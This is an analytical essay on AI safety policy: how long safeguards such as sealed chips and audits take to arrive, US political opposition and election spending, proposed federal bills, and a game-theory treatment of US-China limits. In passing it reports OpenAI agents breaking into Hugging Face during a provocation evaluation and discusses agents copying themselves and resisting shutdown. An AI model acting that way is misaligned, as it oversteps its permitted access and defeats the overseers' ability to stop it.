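Unprotected chips can also be numerous even when they are a small share of the total. Suppose the world has ten million unprotected chips of the H100's speed when the safeguard goes on sale. At 2.3-fold growth they make up only 1 per cent of the total after 4.6 years, but about 4.7 million of them still work. Running together at full speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, in about six hours. It would be hard to gather that many old chips in one place, but a few per cent of them would be enough for a large training run. The share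 is the right measure for Buterin's soft pause, which would switch off most of the world's computing power, but a fixed ceiling on training would also require a register of the old chips.

Replacement can begin only once a finished product exists. If the remaining research on sealed hardware takes three years, design and factory preparation take two, and the new chips then take 2.3 years to reach 90 per cent, the total is a little over seven years. This assumes governments agree on the rules while the engineers are working. Offline licences need at most a year of research, so the total would be about five years if they required new chips, and much less if a software update were enough.

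### Comparing lead times with deadlines

With these lead times, the three planning cases give concrete odds. If the yearly risk is again constant, a measure with a lead time of *N* years arrives before a deadline with a median of *m* years with probability

2^(−*N*/*m*).

| Lead time | Comparable measure | Median of 2 years | Median of 5 years | Median of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Location checks on existing chips, counted from enactment, or a simple treaty on reporting accidents | 84% | 93% | 98% |
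| 18 months | Compulsory audits, counted from the signing of the law | 59% | 81% | 95% |
| 4 years | A broad statute like the AI Act, or a treaty like the Montreal Protocol | 25% | 57% | 87% |
| 7 years | Sealed chips in most of the world's AI hardware | 9% | 38% | 78% |

These odds assume that governments or companies eventually adopt the measure. The chance that they never do has to be deducted separately. The first two rows also leave out the time it takes to pass a law. Voluntary measures, such as METR's work inside Anthropic, avoid that wait.

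Two more years of delay multiply the chances by 0.50, 0.76 and 0.93 in the three cases. For an audit law, the chances would fall to 30, 62 and 89 per cent. Two years is a realistic delay for federal law in the United States, since National Law Review notes that President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. A delay of that length lowers the chances most when the deadline is near. If the median is twenty years, even a complete federal standstill until 2029 lowers them by only a few percentage points.

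The assumption of a constant yearly risk is the weakest part of the calculation. If AI systems become more capable each year, the danger of passing the deadline probably rises too. A simple alternative is to assume that the risk grows in proportion to the time elapsed, which replaces *N*/*m* in the formula with its square. For the same median, this raises the chances of measures that can be ready before the median date and lowers those of later ones. With a median of two years, the chance rises from 84 to 96 per cent for the six-month measure and from 59 to 68 per cent for the eighteen-month measure. It falls from 25 to 6 per cent for the four-year measure, and the seven-year measure has almost no chance.

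Measures also take effect in stages, so a slow one can be useful before it is complete. At 2.3-fold growth, new chips would make up half of the world's AI computing power about eight months after they went on sale. A pause that switched off half of that computing power would be much weaker than the one Buterin wants, but it would still slow large training runs. The AI Act's prohibitions likewise began to apply almost three years before its postponed high-risk rules are due to.

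A slowdown in AI development would raise the odds as much as an equally long political delay would lower them. If companies began to slow down within six months and this moved the deadline back two years, the most Amodei hopes for, a measure that takes four years would have the same odds as one that takes two years without the slowdown. Its chance of being ready in time would rise from 25 to 50 per cent in the shortest planning case, and from 57 to 76 per cent in the middle one. The slowdown helps only if companies start before the original deadline and governments use the extra time to build the safety infrastructure.

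### Building capacity before the need is certain

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a way to shorten the lead time without first settling how dangerous AI is. They think that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years and will need some regulation, but that nobody can yet say which rules. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting legal powers takes years. If governments start only when the danger is obvious, it will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well.

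Most of the preparation is collecting information and finding people who understand it. Companies would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones to a government office. Independent auditors would check whether the companies followed their own safety plans, and the law would protect employees who reported serious dangers even if no company had broken a rule. Winter and Bullock also want a larger budget and a firm legal basis for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. They note that Britain gives its equivalent institute about ten times as much money. They also want a "reserve corps" of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency.

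Some of these measures would require little of companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. Officials abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. When a measure rests on a president's authority alone, the next president can remove it as quickly as the last one introduced it.

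Preparing in advance raises the chance of responding to a danger in time. Suppose convincing evidence of the danger takes a year to appear, politicians take another year to agree, and the institutions take two more years to build. The response arrives after four years, and if the median deadline is two years away, it has a 25 per cent chance of being in time. If governments start building the institutions while they wait for the evidence, the response arrives after two years and the chance rises to 50 per cent. Winter and Bullock also favour "if-then" rules, which legislators pass in advance but which take effect only when a specified event occurs. If both the rule and the institutions were ready, the response could begin as soon as the evidence appeared, after one year, and the chance would be 71 per cent.

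The example favors preparation because it assumes that the evidence will come. A company might pass a dangerous threshold privately, so people who want a pause now can fairly object that waiting for proof is a bet on getting a warning in time. Winter and Bullock answer that governments should prepare even if they ought to do more, because the measures they propose can pass soon. They think stricter proposals, such as a treaty against frontier development, have no realistic chance in the near future.

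### The risk of fixing bad rules early

Winter and Bullock are cautious about strict rules because of how earlier attempts turned out. In 1992, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. Such mistakes are slow to correct, since few bills become federal law (only 27 did in 2023), so a bad statute can easily outlive the technology it was written for.

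Winter and Bullock's main AI example is SB 1047, which would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. That threshold looked sensible in the summer of 2024. The following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model of the time. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months. This is somewhat overstated, since the largest American developers continued to spend far more than $100 million and the law would still have covered them. But it would have missed cheaper models with similar abilities, and changing the threshold would have required a new bill.

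The laws that California and New York did pass have a similar weakness. Both define a frontier model by a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and both reserve their strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California officials must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature still has to make them. Under the amended RAISE Act, New York's new AI office likewise recommends updates to the law in an annual report that starts in 2028. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions itself, as members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten their limits by a vote. This would give unelected officials more power over an important industry.

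They accept that a government with more capacity to regulate might abuse it, so they leave broader emergency powers off their list. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. Several of their other measures would spread safety functions more widely. Public reports would let academics examine companies' claims, and subsidies for outside testing would support more independent evaluators. Confidential reporting to a single agency would concentrate those functions, and would need outside checks to fit a distributed system.

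Early mistakes are harder to correct in hardware than in law. A legislature can quickly repeal a badly designed licensing rule if it has the votes, but a flaw in a sealed chip remains until the owner replaces the chip. Engineers therefore have good reason to test several designs before any government makes one compulsory, and they don't need a law to start.

### When poor odds are good enough

A measure with a 9 per cent chance of arriving in time may still be a bargain. Let *p* be that chance, *r* the amount by which the measure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe if it did arrive in time, *L* the damage the catastrophe would do, and *C* the cost of the measure. It is worth its cost if

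*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and sealed chips would make it one percentage point less likely, a 9 per cent chance of being in time makes the chips worth 0.09 × 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $9 billion. Outside testing that could start in six months might reduce the danger by only a tenth of a percentage point, but its 84 per cent chance of being in time makes it worth $8.4 billion. At a cost of $2 billion each, both would be worth buying. At $20 billion each, neither would be worth buying if the median deadline is two years away. If it is five years away, the chips would be, because their value rises to about $38 billion. All of these figures are invented except the chances of being in time, and the answer depends mostly on *r*, which nobody has measured.

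Winter and Bullock make a bolder version of this argument. They say that even a 5 per cent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost of a measure many times over. This is right if the worst outcome is wasted money, but it can fail for measures that might do harm. For example, a rule that costs $1 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of preventing $100 billion of damage has an expected gain of $4 billion. If the rule also has a 10 per cent chance of locking in a mistake that costs $60 billion, the expected result is a loss of $2 billion. Winter and Bullock allow for this by telling governments to ignore the expense of a measure but to be wary of any that could backfire.

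A government could pay for both sealed chips and outside testing, but a legislature that passes few laws may have time for only one of them. If a campaign for the chips delayed a testing law by two years, the testing would lose half its value, or $4.2 billion, in the shortest planning case. That loss should be counted as part of the cost of the chips.

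## Opposition in the United States and how far it has moved

Whether a law would arrive in time matters only if Congress eventually passes one. The pessimist's argument assumes that the US government will keep refusing binding limits on AI until the deadline. It has refused so far, and Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models by early December 2026. Whether the refusal will last is harder to judge, because several of the people who refused in September lose much of their power in January.

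### Who can block a law

President Trump has the most power to block an AI law and has been the most hostile to one. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that he called the warnings of catastrophe a "hoax" in September 2026. Hindustan Times reports that he also called people who wanted a slowdown "treasonists". His main argument is that the United States has to beat China. He also believes the industry helps drive the American stock market, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He thinks new laws are unnecessary because the government already has plenty of criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

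Republican leaders in Congress are less united than Trump's posts suggest. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that AI companies could "self-police" and that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was writing an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also quotes Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, who rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules. Vice-President JD Vance told companies to stop if they were "building Frankenstein", which puts the duty on them rather than on the government.

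Some conservatives have an objection that does not depend on China. In an editorial, *National Review* was suspicious of companies that ask for regulation once they are ahead, because rules could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from new competitors. That is a good argument against a licence that only rich companies could afford, but a weaker one against laws like California's and New York's, which reserve their strictest duties for the largest developers.

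Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and will hold 56 Senate seats to 44. Hakeem Jeffries, who called for urgent action on AI in September, is set to replace Johnson as speaker. A simple majority can pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so an AI bill supported by every Democrat would still need four Republican senators.

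Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives. So Trump's attitude matters more than that of any Republican in Congress. If he were indifferent and signed what reached him, supporters would need to persuade four Republicans instead of about forty.

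### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and investors have paid for both sides of the argument, mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give the money to candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light federal rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) names the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as donors of $25 million each and lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the other large donors. Leading the Future's rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none goes to elections.

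NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Primary in New York's 12th District | $8 million against Alex Bores, who lost | $15 million for Bores |

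Leading the Future's win rate of 85 per cent is poor evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. If each of its 48 candidates had a 90 per cent chance of winning without its help, about 43 would have won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, says such groups give small sums to likely winners to earn their loyalty and improve the groups' own records. She also calculates that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. But that figure mostly reflects the crypto industry's failure, since $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side went to one crypto campaign in Ohio.

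The AI industry suffered its own large defeat in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Many Republicans lost that night for reasons unrelated to AI, so we can't tell from the result how many votes the issue moved, but the money was not enough to protect Graham in a bad year for her party.

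Bores was Leading the Future's most important target because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, which weakened any warning to other politicians against regulating AI companies. The attack on Bores also angered so many OpenAI employees that Brockman dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million. The group ended the campaign with just over $20 million. It also failed to control some of the candidates it helped. For example, it spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

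Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Two explanations have been reported, and both may be true. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

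The lobby can still prevent a law in Congress, because it needs to stop a bill at only one stage of the process. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Forty-one senators can therefore block a bill, and with 56 Democrats in the chamber, the group can concentrate on the few Republicans who might cross over. But Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money.

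### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why the US government takes up some problems and ignores others that are just as serious. He interviewed people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s, and in a 1984 book he concluded that three things have to coincide. Officials must recognise a problem, often because of an accident; specialists must have a workable proposal ready; and the political moment must be favourable, as it may be after an election or a change in the public mood. Kingdon called this coincidence a policy window. He thought windows soon close, because attention moves on, people leave office, or some gesture leads everyone to believe the problem is being dealt with.

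His account explains why Congress takes an issue seriously better than it explains whether a bill passes, and anyone can make it fit events afterwards. Still, it helps to identify what was missing at each stage of 2026:

| Event | What it contributed | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face (July) | A concrete accident | An agreed bill and willing leaders |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July) | Confirmation of the problem from inside the industry | The tools for slowing down |
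| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic (September) | Mass public attention | An agreed bill and willing leaders |
| Amodei's essay (September) | A proposal that rival chief executives supported | Support from Trump and Johnson |
| White House accord (September) | Trump's involvement | Legal force |
| Elections (November) | Democratic majorities in both chambers from January | An agreed bill, 60 Senate votes and Trump's signature |

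Action seemed closest in September. Coxon wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", in a post with more than 172 million views. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic scientist, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. House Democrats demanded that Congress cancel a recess to pass AI rules. On 15 September Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, spoke at the same Washington rally for a slowdown.

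Trump's opposition was only part of the reason nothing passed. Neither party had agreed on a plan, and several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that same day. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, wanted to pass a short bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch" for their models. In an interview for *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he said that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably until the new Congress met. The public was alarmed before there was a bill that enough people could support. Supporters can settle their differences over a bill without waiting for an accident or an election.

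Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the leading AI companies. It asks the companies to have internal and outside auditors assess safety, and it leaves open later regulation. The accord may make a law easier to pass, since Trump can hardly argue that outside audits are useless in principle, or harder, since opponents can now say that the companies are already dealing with the matter. Kingdon's account allows for both outcomes. By early December there was no sign that Trump would accept a compulsory version.

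Some Republicans have done more than talk. In November Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, became co-chairman of a new House AI safety caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to the government for testing. Hindustan Times calls it the toughest of the bipartisan proposals. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable campaigns for a halt to frontier development, predicts that the position against regulation will "break dramatically". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a break by four Republican senators would be small.

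### What voters object to

Voters have moved further than their representatives, although much of their anger is about data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. On 3 November voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict them. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans included hard-line opposition to data centres in their platforms.

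Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the centre of AI development. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in 2026 he said Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The state went on issuing some, and he lost to an opponent who said the halt existed "in name only". His reversal shows that a politician can quickly abandon a position on AI when an election is near, and that the new position may change little at first.

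A few polls give a better idea of what people want. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* presents a survey of 1,000 adults from August, and other polls covered regulation and AI's pace:

| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | Importance to their vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" | Nazzaro and Frazin |
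| NBC exit poll, November | A new data centre in their community | 76% opposed | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| Academic survey, August | A data centre in their community | 65% opposed | Talking Points Memo |
| NBC exit poll, November | AI's effect on society | Two-thirds expected more harm than help | NDTV Profit |
| AP-NORC, September | The pace of AI development | 64% "too fast" | Associated Press |
| Survey of registered voters, October | The amount of AI regulation | 66% wanted more | National Law Review |

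The first result is hard to interpret because Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question as one about data centres, while Lau and colleagues describe it as one about AI and data centres together. If it combined the two, voters worried about their electricity bills and voters worried about human extinction would have given the same answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher.

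The August survey separates the motives better because respondents explained their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of electricity or water. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI and its makers. Opponents of data centres were also more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers allowed for party and ideology. That does not prove the issue won votes for Democrats, and most Republicans in the CBS poll opposed a local data centre while still voting for Republican candidates.

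None of these questions was about the fear of losing control of AI. "Too fast" comes closest, but someone might say it because of jobs or schools. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which extinction risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. The events of 2026 may have increased that concern.

The difference matters because Congress can address one worry without addressing the other. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. The vote exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto and showed that large bipartisan majorities are possible on an issue connected with AI. But the bill would not require anyone to test a model, so politicians could satisfy many angry voters and still leave frontier development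 alone.

Campaigners disagree about whether to ally with opponents of data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks that fear of losing control to AI will never attract enough supporters by itself. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, worries that a movement that takes up every complaint about AI will drop the issue of extinction when it has to bargain. The election is some evidence for McCoy's view. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan by opposing local data centres, and also wants a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's next senator, proposes to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Leicht's worry won't be properly tested until Congress starts trading one provision for another.

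### What the bills would compel

Three bills illustrate how far apart the proposals are. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and on Roll Call:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) |
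| What companies must do | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents, undergo independent audits | Keep the technical ability to shut their systems down | Not release superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists |
| Who can order a stop | The commerce secretary, if a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The homeland security secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents | The law itself imposes the pause |
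| Effect on state laws | Overrides those on AI development for three years | Not the bill's subject | Not the bill's subject |
| Position in late 2026 | Trahan is rewriting it, perhaps without Obernolte | Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress | Introduced in both chambers in September |

The FRONTIER Act would do the most for distributed safety infrastructure. It would give independent auditors legal backing in every large frontier company, including those that have invited no evaluators. Its emergency power also covers models that a company uses only internally. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Hindustan Times. The attack on Hugging Face probably fell well short of that, so the commerce secretary could have used the emergency power only by arguing that something much worse was about to happen.

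Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could train any AI system as long as it could shut the system down. The bill might have limited the harm in July by forcing OpenAI to show beforehand that it could stop its agents. It would be less effective against an agent that had copied itself to someone else's computers. Kennedy's version is even weaker because only the company could use the switch.

Both of the milder bills depend on a cabinet member to order a model stopped. A commerce secretary serving a president who opposes limits might never judge a risk imminent enough to act. If either bill passed in 2027, the reporting and auditing duties would take effect at once, but the power to stop a model might go unused until 2029. Thune's bill with Klobuchar may avoid part of this problem. People familiar with the negotiations think it would let a court block a model's release, but only if the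 government asked.

The superintelligence ban applies without an official having to act, but it has to define what it bans. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secure systems without permission, and to keep running despite a person's attempts to shut the system down. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If one criterion were enough, the ban could cover models that companies use today. If a model had to meet all of them, developers might argue for years that theirs fell just short.

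No bill on the safety of frontier models had a clear path to a vote at the start of December. All the bills in the table expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors must introduce them again. Reintroducing them takes little time and lets Democrats write new versions for a Congress they control. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate committee responsible for AI, wants compulsory federal standards and opposes overriding stronger state laws.

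### The lesson of SB 1047

Supporters of regulation often assume that a modest bill will meet less opposition than a radical one, and California's SB 1047 is the usual test of that assumption. The bill would have made developers of very expensive models write safety plans, hire an outside auditor every year, protect whistleblowers and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue developers whose models caused serious harm. Several of the largest AI companies fought it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them.

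People who want a pause conclude from this that moderation gains nothing if the industry fights even outside audits and safety plans as though its survival were at stake. They argue that supporters might as well ask for what they think is necessary, and that a serious demand for a pause would at least make audits look like the reasonable compromise. In their view, the mistake of 2024 was to start with the compromise and then bargain down.

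The other reading starts with SB 53, a bill by the same legislator, Scott Wiener, that Newsom signed a year later. It left out SB 1047's annual audits, shutdown duty and special liability for harm, and Anthropic supported it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have since copied its approach, and Illinois restored the audits. So a more modest bill met less opposition, and the stricter duties followed once other states had accepted the basic ones.

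The second reading fits the record better, but it implies that SB 53 passed partly because it asked for so little. According to Hindustan Times, the law didn't even cover the attack on Hugging Face, because that happened during an evaluation designed to provoke bad behaviour. The first reading is still possible, because the failure of the more demanding SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look moderate and so helped it pass. One state's experience with two bills is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

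Opposition in 2026 has also not depended simply on how radical a proposal was. In June, Trahan and Obernolte presented a draft that would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier models into federal law, with better enforcement. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. The fiercest attacks came from safety groups. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes how one group with links to Public First ran advertisements against Trahan that barely mentioned what the draft would do for safety. He doubts that the draft would have passed even without the attacks, but fears that politicians will now hesitate to offer compromises.

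The safety groups refused because they expected public concern to grow and a better offer to follow. Public concern did grow, as the November elections showed. Waiting a year for a stronger bill may be worthwhile if a law can still help in 2030. But if the most important deadline falls in 2028, the groups may have rejected the only federal audits that could have started in time.

The data centre votes show that it also matters who decides. Voters approved nearly every restriction they were offered, even though a moratorium is a much blunter measure than an audit. They could do so directly, without 60 senators or a governor's signature. More radical measures do not always meet more resistance, but opponents have more chances to block a measure in Congress than in a direct vote.

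### Until January 2029

Winning both chambers may have made it harder for Democrats to get Republican votes for the FRONTIER Act. While Republicans held the House, Trahan needed Obernolte's support, and the bill reflected that. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and it would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Most Democrats prefer this version, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Trahan may lose his support and, with it, some of the Republican votes that the bill would need in the Senate.

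Democrats don't agree among themselves either. Their proposals range from technical standards to federal charters for AI companies, like those banks hold, and they disagree about who should be liable for harm. They also have not settled which committees will write the law. Jeffries has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to keep their own authority. National Law Review expects attention to shift quickly to the 2028 presidential election and says a comprehensive law is unlikely without a major incident.

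Hearings can start sooner, because committees can question companies and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models to Congress within 48 hours of detecting it. A request is much weaker than a law, but it could give outsiders information that companies would otherwise keep private. Lawmakers can also attach small measures to bills the president can hardly refuse to sign, as they are trying to do with chip location checks in the annual defence package.

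A safety law could still pass before 2029 in a few ways. Trump might accept limited audits as an extension of his accord. After heavy losses in November, Republicans might decide that opposing regulation is too politically risky before the next election. WilmerHale thinks a major cyberattack using AI could speed up legislation and make lawmakers willing to go further. The attack on Hugging Face in July did not have that effect, but if a similar attack happened in 2027, Democrats would be in control of the agenda and could have a bill ready for a vote.

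If all of this fails, the present veto ends when a new president takes office in January 2029. Brad Carson, co-founder of Public First, predicts that every Democratic candidate in 2028 will favour "a pause of some kind". He leads one side of the fight, and candidates do not always keep their promises. Still, the refusal depends heavily on one man, and public opinion currently favours regulation, so the refusal is less likely to last than if it had settled public support.

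If Trump signed an audit law in mid-2027 and the audits took eighteen months to start, as in Illinois, they would begin about two years after late 2026. If the next president signed it in mid-2029 instead, they would begin about four years after late 2026. In the planning cases, this two-year delay lowers the chance that audits start before the deadline from 50 to 25 per cent if the median time to the deadline is two years, and from 76 to 57 per cent if it is five.

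If the earlier law has a one-in-four chance of passing, and the later one is certain to pass if the earlier one fails, the overall chance is about 31 per cent in the shortest case and 62 per cent in the middle one. Treating the later law as certain is optimistic, because the Senate's 60-vote rule will probably remain after Trump leaves office. Even so, his refusal would make federal audits pointless only if the deadline were very early or another president also refused.

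## Whether the United States and China could both accept limits

A federal law could not stop Chinese companies from training new models, and Trump's main argument against regulation is that the United States has to beat China. Officials in Beijing could make the same argument about the United States. A country that slows down alone loses the race, so neither slows down, even if both would be safer if they stopped together.

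### The race argument in numbers

Economists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two governments each decide once whether to limit frontier development or to race, and neither knows what the other will do. The payoffs here are invented, and a higher number is a better result for the country that gets it:

| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 3 each | United States 0, China 4 |
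| **United States races** | United States 4, China 0 | 1 each |

If China accepts limits, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by accepting limits too. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by accepting limits. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both accepted limits.

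Inspections can change the result. Suppose the two governments agree to limits, and each has a probability *p* of catching the other if it races in secret. A government that catches a cheat starts racing too, which leaves both with 1. The cheat's expected payoff is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*.

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so a country gains nothing by cheating if *p* is at least 1/3. Fairly poor inspections could achieve that. If a violation lasted all year and each quarterly check had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it, the four checks would have a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, chance of finding it.

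But the inspectors would have to catch the cheating early. If the cheat's head start left it with 2 instead of 1 after it was caught, *p* would have to be at least 1/2 to deter it. If it was left with 3, only certain detection would be enough.

Inspections also require some existing trust, because a government that is sure the other will race still does better by racing. If *p* is 0.5, a government should accept limits only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. A 12.5 per cent chance is enough if *p* is 0.8, because a government that accepts limits will probably discover a betrayal in time to respond.

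The winner of the race also has to control what it has built. Suppose the danger of losing control cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, and there are no inspections. Let *q* be the probability that the other country limits. Limiting then brings an expected 3*q*, while racing brings

2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*.

Limiting is worthwhile if *q* is at least 1/2. A government that fears losing control may therefore prefer limits out of self-interest if it thinks the other side will probably accept them too.

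If losing control were as bad as winning is good, and so counted as −4, a 25 per cent chance of it would cut the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2. A 10 per cent chance would cut the payoff only to 3.2, and racing alone would still be slightly better than joint limits. But few people would think human extinction only as bad as victory is good. If extinction counted as −20, a 10 per cent chance of it would cut the payoff to 1.6.

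### Where the disagreement lies

People on both sides of this debate could accept all of the arithmetic. They disagree mainly about the value of racing alone. Call it *W*. With inspections, limits hold if

*p* ≥ (*W* − 3) / (*W* − 1).

If *W* is 10, inspectors have to catch 78 per cent of cheats instead of a third. If *W* is below 3, neither side has a reason to cheat on an agreement the other is keeping.

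Trump puts *W* very high. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters after meeting Xi in November (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. People who fear losing control of AI, such as Christiano and Hinton, would subtract a great deal from *W*.

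Xi has publicly rejected the idea of a contest with a winner. At the White House on 24 September, he described competition between the two economies as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. That is convenient for the leader of the country in second place to say, so his statement is weak evidence of how much Beijing values winning.

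The other large disagreement is over how likely cheating is to be caught. Chip counts could expose a very large hidden training run, but nobody has tested this on a government that wanted to hide one. The United States does not even have a reliable count of the chips smuggled into China.

The table also treats the two countries as equals, but ChinaTalk's argument that the United States could regulate alone and probably keep its lead depends on the United States being ahead. A leader that slowed down a little would not drop to 0. The race argument therefore fails for measures that would slow the United States by less than its lead, such as outside testing, even if China refuses to do anything.

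Governments can also act more than once, each taking a small step and checking whether the other follows before taking the next. If they divided the limits into ten equal steps, a government that kept its word while the other cheated would lose 0.1 at that step instead of 1. This works only if no single step decides the race, and people who expect AI to improve itself very quickly doubt that.

### What the two governments have agreed

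At the start of 2026, the United States and China had no official dialogue on AI under Trump. They had one by December, but neither government had accepted a limit on training.

Trump and Xi took the first step toward limits in Beijing in May, when they agreed to talks on AI between their governments. Bessent said afterwards that the countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesman said the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance, but he did not mention slowing that development.

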